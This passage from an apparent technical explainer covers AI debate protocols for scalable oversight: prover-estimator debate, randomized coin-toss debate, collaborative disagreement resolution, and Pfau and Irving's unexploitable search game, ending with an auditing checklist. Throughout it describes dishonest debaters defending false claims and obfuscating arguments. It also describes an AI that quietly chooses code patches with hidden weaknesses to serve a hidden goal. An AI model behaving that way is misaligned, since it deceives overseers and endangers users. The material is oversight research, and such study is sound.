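However, a rule that punishes only overconfidence lets a debater avoid punishment by claiming very little. The rule must also let the opponent attack confidence that is too low, or reward the debater more for more informative claims. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so they want experiments before anyone relies on such debates.

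If the judge rewards only wins and losses, losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater that expects to lose may therefore try a misleading claim that will probably fail, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. A debater would then no longer benefit from a risky claim that lowers its average score, but the judge would have to provide more information than a verdict.

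### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives one debater the job of stating probabilities. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely her claims are. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes/no question. Bob states a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
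3. Bob states how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

The protocol rewards Alice at three stages, and Bob loses whatever she gains. At the start, a trusted random draw gives "yes" with the probability Bob stated, and Alice receives a fixed reward if the draw matches her answer.

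In each round, another random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule determines whether the larger claim holds. The result is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Alice earns the result minus Bob's earlier estimate if she said "too low", and the estimate minus the result if she said "too high". She therefore gains on average when Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit his estimate for the larger claim and she predicted the direction of the error. At the end, the human verdict replaces the random draw.

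The reward for each stage is ρ times the reward for the one before, so that Bob can't gain from an early lie. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the overall verdict with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose the bug is in the parser, and Alice supports this claim with three tests, all of which do support it. The agreed rule accepts the claim if at least two tests support it, so Bob has to make two fail at once to overturn it. If he picks evenly among the three possible pairs, he always overturns the claim, and each test fails two thirds of the time. So ρ is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. With one round of subclaims, the opening draw is worth 1/ρ² = 0.44, the round 0.67 and the human verdict 1.

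If Bob honestly puts every probability at 1, Alice earns 0.44 from the opening draw and nothing afterward. If he instead gives her claim a probability of 0.5, she earns 0.22 from the draw on average and says "too low". If Bob then tells the truth about the tests, his probabilities are inconsistent, and she earns another 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. If he stays consistent by giving each test a probability of 2/3, she picks any test, says "too low" again, and earns 1/3 when the person confirms it. Either way, Bob loses 0.56 by lying, compared with 0.44 by being honest.

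### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem generalizes this example. It requires a stable argument and provability, which means that some strategy available to Alice answers every subclaim correctly. If both hold on all but a share γ of questions, then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of rounds before the human verdict.

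The soundness theorem covers a dishonest Alice. Suppose she defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9 without contradicting himself. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

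In general, for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average. Her average payoff is then at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin of error that Bob can shrink by computing more. He needs a number of calls to Alice's strategy that grows with 1/η² and exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

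Researchers can use this bound to check whether training has worked. In the example with three tests, an average payoff of 0.40 and a margin of 0.01 would mean that Alice is right on at least 0.39/0.44, or about 88%, of questions. This holds only if Bob responds to her about as well as he can, since a weak estimator lets a dishonest prover get a high payoff. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice.

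The paper proves that Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. The proof needs stability and provability each to hold on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, so the conditions become much stricter as debates get longer. For ρ = 4, five rounds and an accuracy of 95%, each condition may fail on only about one question in 410,000. The full payoff for honesty is then about 0.00024, which would be hard to measure.

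### Whose doubt the protocol records

Bob's first estimate tells a user how uncertain he is. He has to calibrate it to the extent that Alice can check it. If she could tell that answers he rates at 0.6 are right 80% of the time, she could gain by saying "too low" whenever he stated 0.6.

Alice's answer still doesn't express doubt. If Bob's estimate is 0.6, the opening draw matches "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, so she does best on that draw by always saying "yes". The protocol's randomness comes from outside the debaters. A designer who wants uncertainty stated should show the user Bob's estimate as well as Alice's answer.

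The paper suggests that, in practice, Bob's estimates could come from repeated samples or a language model's token probabilities. Both depend on training and temperature, so it seems safer to use a number that Bob states and is rewarded for.

### Arguments that the protocol rejects

An unstable argument may lose even if it is correct. Suppose the protocol keeps the payoffs for ρ = 1.5, but Alice gives a correct proof with ten steps that must all hold. Bob can again assign a probability of 0 to the whole proof and 0.9 to each step. Alice then earns only 0.1, from the human verdict on one step, instead of 0.44. With 100 steps she would earn 0.01, barely more than a liar earns.

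Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, accept this drawback because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a dishonest one. They prove that stable arguments exist if the truth has enough independent evidence behind it, but they note that a human judge may not be able to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

In the discussion of their post, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but doubted that it shows much about whether obfuscated arguments will be a problem in practice. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Barnes also noted that a protocol can always avoid accepting false arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look similar. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests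 having debaters supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and using the protocol for less exact claims.

The definition of stability has also changed. The first version used conditional probabilities, which made the paper's main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

A consistently biased judge is a more serious problem for the parser example. Another commenter asked what happens if people always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could then choose claims that trigger the bias, and Bob would lose either for disagreeing with the human verdict or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias can break the method. If the person judging the last subclaim overrates the case for the memory chip, stating probabilities won't correct the error.

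The newer protocol by Li and colleagues doesn't require debaters to state probabilities, since Bob only has to attack a subclaim or show that the argument is too sensitive. For example, if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, she loses because a single error would overturn the majority. They argue that training is more stable when honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does than when Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

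If each step is ρ-stable, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d in one debate of d rounds, or about one in a thousand when ρ = 4 and d = 5. Provably, no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. This protocol seems better for a designer who wants correct yes/no answers, but it doesn't give the user a probability.

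### When the computation itself is random

Some questions involve randomness that has nothing to do with a debater's doubts, such as noise in a simulation or differences in how people judge the same case. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater, Alice, could exploit this by choosing the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) prevents this by having both debaters contribute to the random draw. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. As long as one debater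 picks its number at random, the other can't control the outcome.

If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge checks only that step. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves one study out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the study goes to a group of human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

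Alice's 3/4 is a prediction about people's judgments, not her credence that the study is flawed.

The method requires that small errors in these probabilities can't add up to a large error in the final answer. An average of many yes/no answers meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd doesn't, because changing one answer reverses the result. Let K be the largest factor by which the computation can multiply an error in the judges' probabilities. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the computation, and the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time.

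With the constants in the proof, one check still takes about 20 million human answers, even if K is 1. A rougher check would need far fewer. About 70 raters are enough to distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 60% with 80% power.

The coin toss is useful in other debates too. If a designer wants a debater to give answers in proportion to its credences, the debater can state the distribution and a separate program can draw an answer from it. The user then gets the probabilities as well as the answer, and it no longer matters that language models are bad at sampling.

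### How the debaters choose their answers

A designer can prevent mixing by assigning the answers, for instance having Alice argue for the parser and Bob for the chip. This suits yes/no questions and experiments. But the debate then shows only whether the judge catches false claims, not whether debaters prefer to tell the truth.

Letting debaters change their minds may bring out more of what they know. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In one condition, each model had to defend its first answer. In the other, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, stated their confidence as high, medium or low, and could adopt the other's answer. Weak model judges were right 49.2% of the time when answers were fixed and 62.1% when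 the models could switch.

The models agreed in the end in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. So the 62.1% mainly measures how often the models settled on the right answer, and in most of the other cases they agreed on a wrong one. Always accepting the first answer of the better model in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%.

The models' stated confidence didn't help much either. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" as 0.75 and measured the squared error. A model that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The four models scored between 0.07 and 0.14 when right and between 0.41 and 0.55 when wrong, so they often sounded confident whether they were right or wrong. Nobody had trained them to state their confidence accurately. The protocol also assumes that the debaters are trying to find the truth, whereas a debater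 trained only to win has no reason to concede.

If debaters choose their own answers, having them choose in turn also removes the mixture. In the parser example, the second debater always gives the best reply to the first one's answer, so the first picks the answer that loses least often. Blaming the parser loses 60% of debates against its best reply, blaming the chip 70%, and blaming the driver 80%. The first debater therefore always blames the parser, which is the true cause, and the second always blames the chip. A user should then take the first debater's answer, even though the second wins more often.

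Unfortunately, this depends on the win rates. If the chip answer beat the parser answer in 80% of debates, the first debater would lose least often by blaming the chip, so it would give that false answer every time.

Answering in turn also affects the judge. Designers may want the two answers to differ, because debaters learn little from a debate between identical answers. If the first debater takes the best answer, the second is left with a worse one, and a judge who knows the order will learn to distrust the second debater. Once the judge sides with the first debater by default, that debater can make claims without supporting them, and training no longer rewards it for being right.

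Hiding the order from the judge helps, but a debater could still argue that its opponent's answer looks like a reply to its own. In a more elaborate design, two models choose the answers and two others argue for them without knowing who answered in which role.

If both debaters answer at the same time, the judge can't hold the order of their answers against either of them. Irving and colleagues warn that this may be noisier and harder to learn, because the best strategy may be to randomize. They also suggest playing two debates with the roles swapped, or giving one side a fixed number of extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second.

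Two copies of the same model will often give the same answer, in which case a designer can redraw both answers until they differ. In the parser example, this doesn't change the equilibrium, because the mixture of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 has an average margin of zero against every answer, and discarding ties leaves it at zero. The truth wins 36% of the remaining debates, instead of 33%. But if both debaters almost always give the same false answer, redrawing takes a long time and may rarely produce the debate that would expose that answer.

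An entropy bonus, which rewards debaters for varying their answers, makes such debates more common. For a fixed list of answers, it has the same effect as a KL penalty toward a reference policy that gives every answer equally often. Designers can phase out the bonus during training, which restores the original mixture. Answers sampled before it is gone partly reflect its effect.

### When randomness is wanted

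All these rules treat a random answer as a problem, but when many answers are equally good, the way an AI chooses among them can be dangerous. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers an AI that gives correct answers but uses its freedom of choice for a hidden purpose. For example, among several working patches for the parser, it could always pick one with a weakness it can use later.

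They propose a game that makes this choice unpredictable:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an output of similar quality that isn't evil by the same rule.

Suppose there are six equally good patches. Bob does best by accepting one at random and labeling the other five evil. Alice wins only if she picks the accepted one. If she favored any patch, Bob could avoid accepting it, so in equilibrium she gives each patch one sixth of the time. Her answers vary, but this doesn't mean she is unsure or lying.

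Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one of similar quality. Under this assumption, an AI that chooses uniformly at random gives a good output at least half the time. If three of the six patches have a hidden weakness, a malicious Alice who would otherwise always pick a weak patch does so only half the time when she has to choose uniformly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the game would also corrupt an honest AI. If Alice picked only the three safe patches, Bob could win every time by accepting one of the weak patches and labeling the rest evil. Training would then push Alice toward giving weak patches half the time too. Greenblatt saw no way to get from an AI that is evil half the time to one that is almost never evil.

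The proposal was defended on the grounds that "half" is a worst case. If 99% of high-quality outputs are safe, choosing uniformly among them gives a safe one 99% of the time, so an AI that is always good is close to the equilibrium. Greenblatt answered that this relies on Alice choosing evenly among all good outputs, which the proposal had set out to avoid. Training an AI to choose this evenly is probably infeasible, so Pfau and Irving want to limit Bob to simple rules that a short prompt can express.

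According to the defense, the game might stop an AI from giving only a narrow range of answers or from serving the same hidden goal across many answers. Keeping the total chance of any harmful output low would require a much stronger assumption, and the defense expressed doubt that it would hold for hidden weaknesses in code. Greenblatt's objection therefore seems right if one bad patch would be a disaster. The game is more useful if harm requires many choices that work together.

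Greenblatt prefers a KL penalty that keeps the AI's behavior close to what people would do. People take over the AI's work partway through and continue it as well and as safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate them and serves as the reference policy. If two patches earn the same reward, the penalty keeps their relative frequency as it is in the reference policy. So if people choose a weak patch in 2% of such cases, the trained AI should also choose it in 2% of them, rather than in half.

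Pfau and Irving's side of the discussion welcomed adding a penalty of this kind. But it needs a continuing supply of human work, and people may not be able to show a much more capable AI what to do. Pfau and Irving's side doesn't want to rely on having people who can do this for AI systems that do research at that level. Greenblatt wouldn't be satisfied with an ordinary model as the reference, because it might be much less capable than people or might itself be scheming.

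An entropy bonus wouldn't solve the problem either. An AI could earn it by renaming variables while leaving the same weakness in every patch. To test whether the game does better, researchers could train a model to write code with hidden weaknesses, have it play the game, and measure whether the rate of weaknesses returns to normal.

### A checklist for auditing a debater

- **Read the rules.** Find out whether the debater could state probabilities or plead ignorance, and what it earned for doing so. If it had to name one answer, its silence about doubt means little.
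- **Get the settings.** Ask the developer for the reference policy, the penalty strength, any entropy bonus and the sampling temperature.
- **Ask again.** Put the same question to the debater several hundred times. Change the order of the options, and test whether the answer still varies when the evidence and reasoning stay fixed.
- **Measure the win rates.** Have debaters argue every pair of likely answers, look for an unbeaten one, and compare the observed mixture with the equilibrium for those training settings.
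- **Change one thing at a time.** Give the debater a new judge and the same evidence, then new evidence and the same judge.
- **Check its knowledge.** Use questions with known answers, and compare its frequencies with the credences that a copy states under a proper scoring rule.
- **Test its pleas of ignorance.** Count how often it says "we can't tell" when it knows the answer, and how often it gives a definite answer when it doesn't.
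- **Look for several right answers.** If there are any, check whether its choices across many questions serve a common purpose.
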